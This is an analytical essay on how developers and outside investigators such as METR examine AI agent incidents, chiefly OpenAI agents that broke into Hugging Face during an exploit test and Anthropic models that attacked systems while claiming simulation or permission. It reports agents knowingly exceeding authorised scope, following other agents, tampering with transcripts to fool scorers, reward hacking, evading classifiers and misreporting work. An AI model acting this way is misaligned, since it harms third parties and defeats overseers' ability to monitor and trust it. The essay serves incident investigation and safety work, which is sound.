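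In each task, an agent had to exploit one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of hidden data. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to calculate the data without breaking into anything. They held back from submitting it because they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. Instead, they broke into another company, largely to learn about this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully almost at once.

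To study motives, the investigators had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. Of these, 97 expressed interest in how the scorer worked, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. At least 86 must have wanted both, so these totals don't show which mattered more. The analysts also judged that about 60% of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these judgments closely, and they think the two motives were often hard to separate.

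The agents' conduct supports the same conclusion. They could already calculate the hidden data, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so stolen answers would have been of limited use. The agent that coordinated most of the cheating research hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. However, its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

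An experiment could have tested this explanation. If the agents attacked to get past the imagined check, telling them that nobody would read their transcripts should have stopped most of them. But OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal model after the incident, and told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This precaution was sensible, but it greatly limited the evidence. Wijk and colleagues could only read what the main model had already written, whereas Anthropic reran its models thousands of times to test their excuses.

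### Impossible tasks and requests from other agents

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken through the specified flaw. They included these targets unintentionally, because it is often hard to tell whether a flaw can be exploited. According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent with an impossible task would search widely for a way to cheat. It would often try to download other versions of the target program, which led it to OpenAI's package server and so to the message board.

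Agents given an impossible task did not always join the attack. If OpenAI ran at least 20,000 agents and spread the tasks evenly, at least 6,000 had an impossible task, and no more than a fifth of those can have joined the message board. The rest may never have found the board, so their absence doesn't show that they were more scrupulous. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. Contact with other agents therefore seems to have mattered a great deal, though agents that reached the board were already looking for ways to cheat.

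Agents on the board assigned one another work. The main coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Of the 100 new attackers sampled, 25 joined at least partly because another agent had assigned them a role. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate with others in certain cases, so they may have treated these assignments as instructions. That would help explain their conduct, but it wouldn't authorise the attack, because an agent can't pass on permission it doesn't have.

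Some agents treated the board as an authority even on ethics. One agent could have emailed a real researcher from a hijacked account to ask for access to a dataset. It asked the board for consent first. Another agent refused, calling this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. Both were taking part in a much more serious intrusion at the time.

Agents also ran experiments for the group that could ruin their own chances of passing. A model interested only in its own score should have left those risks to others, but Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding. However, many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their attempts by looking at the hidden data, or had little time left, so they may have risked little by volunteering. It is therefore reasonable to summarize the incident as agents wanting a high score, but that summary leaves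 out a tendency to help other agents, which may also appear in other kinds of work.

### What the agents recognised as out of scope

The agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw. The investigators had AI analysts check 10 to 30 randomly chosen transcripts and found strong evidence that agents often recognised that they were doing something unintended. The investigators saw no agent conclude that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

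An agent that writes that it lacks permission and then attacks is knowingly committing a violation. Mythos 5 had claimed that its targets were simulated, and Claude Opus 4.7 had claimed to have permission, but the quoted agents claimed neither. An admission is also better evidence than an excuse, because an agent looking for a reason to continue gains nothing by writing that it lacks permission.

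It is much less certain how many of the 700 attackers recognised this. Even if all of a random sample of 30 had recognised it, as many as one attacker in ten might not have. The actual sample also came from an early set of about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators later ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts, but none checked this again. The charge of knowing violation is therefore well supported for particular agents and likely but unproven for most of the others.

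Agents that recognised a limit rarely respected it. One agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out. Another refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered warning a person, but none that gave a warning. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to report and didn't look for one.

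The evidence on concealment is mixed. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both companies, and at least 20% showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts (about half, by an earlier, looser count). In every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the aim of the tampering was to fool the automated scorer. This suggests the agents knew they were breaking the rules of the test, but it is weaker evidence that they meant to hide the attack from people.

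The searches found only rare and weak signs of that second aim. In one of the clearest cases, an agent submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face project and labelled it routine diagnostics. The investigators could not rule out worse examples, especially if there were only a few.

### How complete the records were

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The investigators' understanding of the incident changed so much over the next two visits that a report based only on the first would have missed some of their most important findings.

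| Visit | Transcripts available | Message board entries available | What the investigators could say |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30–31 | About 80, then about 280 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million on the last day | They could draw no confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | 1.2 million | They understood the agents' reasoning better, but most of the relevant activity was missing |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | They had the vast majority of the activity, and discovered that agents had falsified some records |

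(Most of the 1.2 million entries are fragments of files, which is why the number of messages and files is so much smaller.)

The investigators found the gap by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and traced about a quarter. It then gave the investigators every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that matched a simple search for use of the board. This time they could link 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the set. If 5% of all messages had come from agents outside the set, a sample of 100 would have only about a 4% chance of including one or fewer of those messages.

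OpenAI seems to have acted in good faith. On August 3, the investigators had offered to proceed with incomplete data if they could disclose that it was incomplete, and OpenAI at first accepted because collecting more would take time. But a developer that selects transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion will mostly find agents intruding, and may miss the projects that led them to do so. Even when the developer is honest, an outside investigator needs to know how it selected the records.

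Technical interruptions had removed small parts of many transcripts, some transcripts ended early, and agents had exchanged a minority of their messages elsewhere. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators estimated when each one happened from moments when an agent had checked the time. In tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off. An investigator trying to show that an agent read a warning before it attacked should check whether that part of the timeline is reliable.

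Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, at least 96 in all, so that they don't match what the agent did. Every example the investigators found was a small and obvious test. Their search missed at least one case they already knew about, so the true share is probably higher, and a thorough falsification might leave no visible sign. The agents apparently hadn't managed to erase past entries, at least by July 13, but they could falsify new ones. That makes records the agents couldn't reach, such as network logs, more important.

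### Using a participant as the analyst

The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. If the average were only two million, one person working full-time would need about 65 years to read them. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators read selected passages and checked what they could, but they admit they had to defer substantially to Sol.

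Sol made ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of one early chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators didn't notice some of the errors for a while, and they expect that others remain. They believe a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of Sol's mistakes.

Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. Its summary of the malicious code labelled as diagnostics did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. When the investigators asked another Sol agent to look again, it showed the same tendency. It suggested that the first might have made the conduct sound too concerning, partly because the attacker had approval from the message board, whose members were other agents, many of them also attackers.

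This bias makes Sol likely to miss deception, so the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is among the least secure. The finding that agents recognised the attack as out of scope is more secure, because Sol reported it despite the bias and the investigators could read the quoted passages themselves.

Copies of Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't notice Sol lying to them, but they aren't confident they would have caught it. They worried that reading about agents helping one another might make their analysts more inclined to do the same.

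A model from another company would remove that conflict of interest but could bring a different bias. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes one of the few public cases that arose from customer use. Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the matchmaking company Keeper, asked Google's Gemini 4 Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the company's code. Gemini reported that Claude had added rules to ignore members' stated skin-tone preferences and had "intentionally sabotaged" a model that estimates IQ. Anthropic denies that Claude secretly sabotages customers' work.

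Kozloski then published a timeline, which Gemini had summarised from work logs, messages and the code's history. According to the timeline, Keeper's machine-learning lead told Claude to keep every preference unless it hurt accuracy. Helper agents set some aside, and one labelled ethnicity a "protected trait". A review agent said a person should decide, but another agent deleted the preferences anyway, and Claude reported the change as a fix.

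If the logs are genuine, they show that Claude acted against an instruction and gave a misleading account of its work, but they don't establish sabotage. The agents may have failed to pass the instruction on, and the same rule discarded preferences about features that the software didn't track, such as freckles. Kozloski's question had already suggested the answer to Gemini. A fairer test would be to show Gemini the same code without mentioning sabotage or Claude, then again with a human named as the author, and see whether it still uses the word "intentionally".

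### What the agreement left out

METR had earlier proposed that people investigating a misalignment incident should also ask whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement with OpenAI excluded all three questions. They matter most to anyone deciding whether to trust the same model with other work, and investigating 1,300 transcripts from one test doesn't answer them.

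Several researchers told the investigators that, since at least May 2026, the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards. These accounts hint at a pattern, but the investigators could not pursue them and recorded them in a footnote.

The choice of questions also favoured one kind of explanation. The question that OpenAI added led the investigators to examine how a flawed test had encouraged the attack, and their answer is convincing. But no outside investigator examined how OpenAI's training had contributed, and OpenAI removed from the report some details about how it had trained and used the internal model. Readers could easily conclude that the test was the main cause, even though the investigators had no opportunity to compare its effect with that of training.

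The inquiry also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs, so it provides no independent assessment of whether staff should have stopped the tests in June. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before both reports were published on August 26, so their work isn't independent confirmation of it.

### Redactions and METR's reasons for accepting them

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that researchers and evaluators worry the leading AI companies have too much influence over independent reviews, because the companies control what reviewers see and restrict what they publish. OpenAI did both. The investigators' private report quoted over 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. Readers can't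 check whether a paraphrase makes an agent sound more or less aware of what it was doing.

As partial protection against misleading cuts, Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on wording to describe redactions. Their report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers who trust the investigators' judgement of what was important can therefore infer that the published conclusions don't depend on something hidden.

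METR accepts such terms because it depends on good working relationships with AI companies. The investigators knew that a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They acknowledge that this concern affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

This argument is reasonable for an inquiry that OpenAI could have refused. Without the inquiry, the public would know far less about what the agents recognised and would have no outside account of the falsified records. But the same argument would justify accepting almost any terms, since a company can always threaten to refuse the next inquiry. The argument also gives readers a reason to rely more on the report's numbers and quotations than on its praise for OpenAI's openness.

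NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but that AI companies give it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Taking no fee therefore removes only part of the financial pressure on METR, because a company could make its work much harder by withdrawing that access and those tokens.

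### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

METR's agreement to review Anthropic's four incidents, announced on September 9, has broader terms than the one with OpenAI. It runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic has allowed its employees to share confidential information. METR should therefore be able to look for a broader pattern, which it could not do at OpenAI. It will also examine the January incident, which Anthropic had studied in less depth than the others.

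METR's other work at Anthropic shows how much the terms can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have blocked the review entirely, but it made no redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic also announced on October 15 that six METR employees would have access to its internal systems, and CNA reports that they can publish on risks and incidents without prior approval.

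| METR's work | What METR could see | What the company could keep out of print |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | About 1,300 transcripts and the main message board, over six days | Any non-public information |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Transcripts beyond the incident period and confidential information from staff, over eight weeks or more | Not stated in Anthropic's summary of the agreement |
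| Review of Anthropic's misalignment risks | The internal risk report | Anything, including the whole review |
| Anthropic's research speed | Extensive internal data and staff interviews, over about 11 weeks | Any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it was missing |
| Six METR staff inside Anthropic | Systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Limited categories, such as customer data and some details of model design |

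The study of research speed shows that wide access doesn't guarantee a report that others can check. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi regretted that the removed material included the analysis of what might slow progress. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help other companies speed up too.

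That defence is much weaker for an incident inquiry, because an account of what Claude recognised before it attacked a company would rarely help a competitor build a better model. Anthropic might have good reason to withhold the names of affected organisations or details of an unfixed flaw, but it could publish most of the reasoning and the results of reruns.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the November study is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents. METR does not appear to have published anything from that investigation as of early December 2026. Eight weeks from Anthropic's announcement would have ended in early November, so METR may have extended the work or may still be preparing its report. Anthropic is still the main source for the explanation of the four incidents.

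Based on these inquiries, a company that wants an outside opinion on its deleted monitoring script should supply every transcript that matches a simple rule, such as all runs that touched the script's folder, and keep the same version of the agent available for reruns. The investigator can then take a random sample of deletions from the file system's own log and look for each one in the transcripts. If only a quarter of them appear, the company has left out most of the relevant runs, even if it believes it has handed over everything.

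## How should the findings change the lasting response?

A developer can pause an agent without knowing why it misbehaved, but a lasting remedy has to fit the cause. A filter that requires approval for destructive commands would probably restrain a confused agent, but an agent that was avoiding monitoring could get around the filter by emptying the monitoring script instead of deleting it, or by stopping the process that runs it.

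Anthropic saw a difference of this kind when it tested what would have happened if its auto mode classifier had blocked two of its models during the 2026 break-ins. Claude Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company and went back to gathering information. Claude Mythos 5 often tried a similar action, and the classifier blocked it again. The changes Mythos 5 made between attempts were fairly simple, so Anthropic expects that the classifier would mostly have stopped it, but the company ran too few tests to know how often it would have got through. Trying again doesn't prove a knowing violation, since a merely persistent model would do the same. But a developer who had tested the block only on Opus 4.7 would have overestimated how well it works.

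### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Remedy | Test of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | State the permitted scope and the priorities as orders | Staff word the request in many ways, and the agent leaves the script alone or asks |
| Broken environment | Repair the tool or task, and give the agent a permitted way to stop | Staff break a different tool, and the agent reports the fault or stops |
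| Lack of skill | Give the agent easier work, better tools or more training | The agent succeeds at unfamiliar tasks of the same difficulty |
| Reward for cheating | Repair the training tasks that rewarded it, and retrain from a version saved before the habit formed | The retrained model leaves unfamiliar loopholes alone |
| Recklessness | Train the agent to stop when it may cause harm, and require approval for irreversible actions | Late in a long run, the agent meets signs of harm but no explicit ban, and stops |
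| Knowing violation | Use controls that work without the agent's cooperation, and retrain or withdraw the model | A copy with orders to evade the controls fails, and the agent behaves the same when it believes nobody is watching |

Most of these tests change the details of the original incident. If staff repair the search tool and the deletions stop, they learn that the broken tool triggered the deletions, but not what the agent will do when another tool breaks. The test for recklessness comes late in a run because Mythos 5 obeyed a reminder of its scope far less often after a few more turns.

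The wording of an instruction matters too. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence is a claim about the environment that can be false, as it was in the 2026 tests.

An agent may need more than one remedy because the causes overlap. For example, an agent may have become reckless because its training rewarded cheating, but repairing the training tasks would not fix the model already in use.

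Staff also need to know how widely to apply a remedy. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated egregiously at puzzles and that instructions rarely stopped it, but that most of the cheating disappeared when the model played against a human. A developer who knew this could restrict the model's unsupervised work and leave much of its other work unrestricted.

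### How much proof a lasting measure needs

Developers should be more certain of the cause before taking measures that cost more or are harder to undo. In a hypothetical example, an agent would do $100,000 of damage over the next year if it is mistaken and $10 million if it knowingly breaks rules. The company can choose among three measures.

| Measure | Cost | Damage left if it was a mistake | Damage left if it was a knowing violation | Best choice when the chance of a knowing violation is |
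|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before deletions | $20,000 | $10,000 | $7 million | Below about 10% |
| Isolation and independent monitoring | $500,000 | $10,000 | $2 million | About 10% to 50% |
| Withdrawal and retraining | $1.5 million | None | None | Above about 50% |

The last column is each measure's cost plus the damage it would leave, weighted by the probability of each cause. The approval rule is worth having even if staff are certain the cause was a mistake. In the earlier example, staff initially put the chance of a knowing violation at 5%, which justifies only that rule. A first suspicious result raised the chance to 30%, enough to justify isolation. A second would raise it to 68%, enough to justify withdrawal, if the two experiments were independent, but only to 46% if they shared a flaw.

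Courts similarly require more proof to imprison someone than to award damages, but developers shouldn't give an agent the protection that a criminal trial gives a defendant. If an agent that knowingly broke the rules could do $100 million of damage, withdrawing it would become the best choice once the probability of a knowing violation reached about 5%, which was the staff's estimate before they ran any tests.

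Developers need stronger evidence for an irreversible response than for an equally disruptive one they can undo, because they may learn more later. Suppose a company suspends a model because it sees a 60% chance that the model intended harm. If a new experiment lowers that estimate to 20%, the company can restart the model. Had it deleted the model, it could not have run the experiment or restarted the model. Developers should therefore almost never delete a suspect model, since encrypting it and restricting access prevents nearly as much harm.

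### When the inquiry ends without an answer

Some inquiries will end with several explanations still possible. The company should act on its latest probabilities, even if none is close to certain. If it sees a 30% chance that the agent acted deliberately, it should isolate and monitor the agent, even though a mistake is more likely. It should also prefer measures that would help whichever of several causes is right. For example, giving the agent a permitted way to stop would help if it had a broken tool and might restrain it if it was reckless. The incident file should list the remaining explanations and the evidence that would distinguish between them.

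One objection is that developers will exploit this care about proof, since a company that profits from an agent can always ask for one more experiment and controls the budget for experiments. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* answers a related complaint, that developers won't withdraw a model whatever the evidence, by pointing out that many measures lie between doing nothing and withdrawal. A company can accept closer monitoring that makes the model less useful, or give its safety team more staff and computing power. Even a company racing its rivals has a reason to act, since a model that sabotages research would slow the company down.

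This is a good answer to anyone who treats uncertainty as a reason to do nothing. It answers the worry about delay less well, because a company with a range of intermediate measures can choose the least demanding one and call it a response. Developers could make both that choice and delay less attractive by writing down their thresholds before testing begins and setting a date when the stricter measure takes effect unless the inquiry has ruled out the worse cause.

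### What Anthropic found in its training

Anthropic has described choosing the more convenient of two versions of Mythos 5 when the evidence was uncertain. It trained the first version partly on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded the model on those tasks only if it accepted failure. It trained the second without these tasks and penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation between training runs, and staff found it much more usable. Anthropic had weak evidence that the impossible tasks made models lazy and little evidence that they helped. It released the second version and now believes that dropping the tasks was a mistake.

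The evidence for this view comes from a later experiment. Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through Mythos 5's training and trained it further on a wider range of alignment tasks. It then tested this version, the original midway copy and the released Mythos 5 on 12 scenarios that encourage biased reasoning and were not used in training. An AI grader scored the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The midway copy averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the version with more alignment tasks about 2.8.

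The extra training probably reduced biased reasoning. It may not account for the whole reduction if the comparison version was also not penalized for asking clarifying questions. That penalty might discourage a model from checking whether it has permission.

It is less clear that a lower score means less harm. Claude Opus 4.6 showed more biased reasoning than Mythos 5 on this test, but in Anthropic's simulation of the break-ins it took severely harmful actions in 21% of runs, while Mythos 5 did so in 82%. To show that the remedy works, Anthropic would need to compare how often the two versions do harm, as well as how they reason.

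Anthropic also searched its training records and found no single root cause of the problem. A classifier flagged mild biased reasoning in 3.4% of attempts early in Mythos 5's training and 2.0% late in training. If training had rewarded such reasoning, the share should have risen. The most common form, about 42% of the flagged cases, was arguing that the tests wouldn't check for a violation.

A rarer pattern looks more like the real incident. In some computer-use tasks where faults had removed the intended solution, Mythos 5 guessed passwords or reset other accounts while writing that this was acceptable in a simulation. This happened in about 0.025% of its training attempts and also became less common as training continued. The model was right that those tasks were simulated, so tasks like these could be one source of its habit of assuming it is in a simulation.

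### Why a simulated retest is weak evidence

Anthropic ran its newer models through the same simulation. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something like faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. About a third of runs were still severely harmful (31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1), a large improvement on 82%.

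It is hard to say what these figures imply for real systems, because every target in the simulation is fake. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were fake, and they were right. They might have stopped if the target had been a real company, or they might have assumed that a real company was fake, as Mythos 5 did, and attacked it.

The set-up also raises the rates, because another AI model builds each scenario, writes the messages from the people in it and tries to draw out misconduct. Nobody knows how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permission, so a developer can't convert 31% into an expected number of incidents. If the tested model suspects a test, it could also behave better than it would in real work, which would make the figure too low.

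Results also depend heavily on the scenario. Anthropic replayed single turns from the real transcripts with different models in control. Opus 5 held back every time at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to uploading its malicious package, but almost never at the point where the internal research model had begun attacking its neighbours. A developer who ran only one of these replays could have judged Opus 5 safe or unsafe, depending on which one they ran.

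Simulated retests are more useful for comparing models under the same conditions, and developers usually learn more from a failure than from a pass. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's production models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on cheatable tasks did so in 38% of runs. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce this kind of conduct, but not that it did so in Mythos 5.

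### How training may have reinforced OpenAI's incident

OpenAI's inquiry points more directly to training. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns behind the attack: cheating for reward, persisting at seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents. OpenAI found signs of these in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward.

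In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the testing interface, reached the original and copied it, and the grader rewarded the result. In another example from OpenAI, an agent had to publish a post with a specified update time, but its tools couldn't set the time. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and earned its reward.

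Such probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model involved in the attack. Agents also learned to leave each other messages through channels OpenAI had not meant them to use. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

We would expect this pattern if training had reinforced the conduct, and Anthropic looked for it in its own records but didn't find it. But other things also change during training, including the model's ability to find flaws. OpenAI could test its account more directly by taking a copy of the model from before the rise, training it without the faulty tasks and comparing the results, as Anthropic did with its alignment tasks.

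Impossible tasks also contributed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's lasting changes address several causes at once, which makes sense when nobody can say how much each contributed. It is expanding graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and building training tasks that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. It is moving risky work into more isolated sandboxes and setting severity thresholds that determine whether staff contain a problem immediately, correct it during training or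 fix it before the next run.

In a test that OpenAI built after the attack, running a model with the public product's instructions and software could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is the most relevant result for customers' agents, and it supports OpenAI's view that the attack was unusual. However, the test has the weaknesses of any retest, and OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary.

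A real incident soon tested the new procedures. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on September 20, an agent in training got past a network restriction and contacted a public chatbot, although OpenAI meant it to work offline. Monitoring alerted staff after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. If staff had classed the alert as severe, this was well past OpenAI's 30-minute limit for such alerts. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

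The commentator thezvi welcomed OpenAI's willingness to pause and invest in safeguards, but objected that the company still treats alignment as a practical engineering problem. The September incident suggests that even the engineering was unfinished, since monitoring detected the problem quickly but the response was slow. It doesn't settle whether OpenAI's view of alignment is right.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

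On September 28, 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because of the model's conduct in internal tests, not because it had harmed anyone outside. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and tended to go beyond what it was authorised to do without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

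OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra before it had explained the model's conduct. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says that the company planned to study the root causes further and reuse the model's base for more training. This fits a standard that requires more proof for responses that are harder to reverse. A delay is expensive but reversible, and customers who never had the model don't have to replace it. A false report to a user is a good reason for delay whether the model was deceiving anyone or had lost track of its own work.

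Jain described a trade-off much like the one Anthropic faced with Mythos 5. Mint reports that the new model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. The two companies chose differently, but OpenAI had the 2026 incidents to learn from.

A high bar for release would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which came mainly from an internal model. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as saying that development inside the company should be safe too, but that the bar is "extremely high" for models that reach users.

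### Training that may hide the problem

Penalising a model in training whenever its chain of thought contains bad reasoning may teach it to hide misconduct. Training would reward the model equally for giving up the misconduct and for continuing it without writing about it, and the second may be easier to learn. The developer would then see fewer flags and could conclude that the penalty had worked, even though it had damaged one of the best tools for checking.

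Anthropic tries not to train on the chain of thought for this reason, but found in spring 2026 that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its runs. It froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in April, rebuilt the system around them and added safeguards against a repeat. It also modified the classifier that detects escape attempts during training so that models would not learn to evade it.

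It is safer to reward what the agent does, as Anthropic does when it rewards stopping on impossible tasks. Staff should then judge the result from tool calls, file changes and network records. If flags based on the chain of thought fall by 90% while unauthorised deletions stay level, the model has probably learned to write less about the deletions.

### Returning an agent to service

After OpenAI's July restart, agents quickly found new routes to the internet, which shows the risk of fixing only the known fault. OpenAI then approved the return of models one workload at a time, each with its own restrictions and monitoring. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), a significant number of workloads were still waiting in August to meet a tougher security standard.

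The company with the deleted script should return its agent to service only when:

- staff have searched for similar runs and restored the monitoring
- the remedy for the likeliest cause has passed its test
- a control that doesn't need the agent's cooperation covers any worse cause that staff haven't ruled out
- somebody who isn't responsible for the product's deadline has approved the restart

A test without failures is good evidence that a repair worked only if it includes enough runs. Suppose the agent deleted the script in 12 of 100 reruns before the repair and in none of 100 afterwards. The true deletion rate could still be as high as about 3%, the 95% upper confidence limit. If the agent faced the same situation in 1,000 sessions a month, it could delete the script up to about 30 times a month. Staff would need about 3,000 runs without a deletion to lower the upper limit to 0.1%.

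The agent should start with narrow permissions and work that staff can easily undo. Before restarting a test, Anthropic asks its partners to confirm that each task has a solution and to have the model try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision and without internet access. The same checks would suit a coding agent before it regains access to live systems. Some measures can also apply to training. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of work on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. It then corrected the tasks and resumed from an earlier version.

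### Reopening a closed case

A closed case should stay closed only while the reasons for closing it hold, so the company needs to keep the records and a runnable copy of the agent. It should reopen the case if the conduct recurs after the remedy, if an experiment contradicts the accepted explanation, or if staff find that the original search missed relevant runs. Within six weeks of Anthropic's July account, an experiment had contradicted its explanation and staff had found relevant runs that the original search missed.

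Releasing a new model built from the same base is another good reason to repeat the old tests, since the new model may have inherited the disposition without the remedy. Staff should be able to reopen a case when new evidence could change the response, even without proof that the first conclusion was wrong.

Later evidence may also make a knowing violation seem less likely. Suppose the company isolates its coding agent because staff estimate a 30% chance of a knowing violation, and the maker of the search tool later reports a bug that hid some results during the week of the deletions. Staff should reproduce the bug and run the agent with and without it. If the deletions happen only with the bug, the company can lift burdensome controls such as isolation but keep the approval rule.
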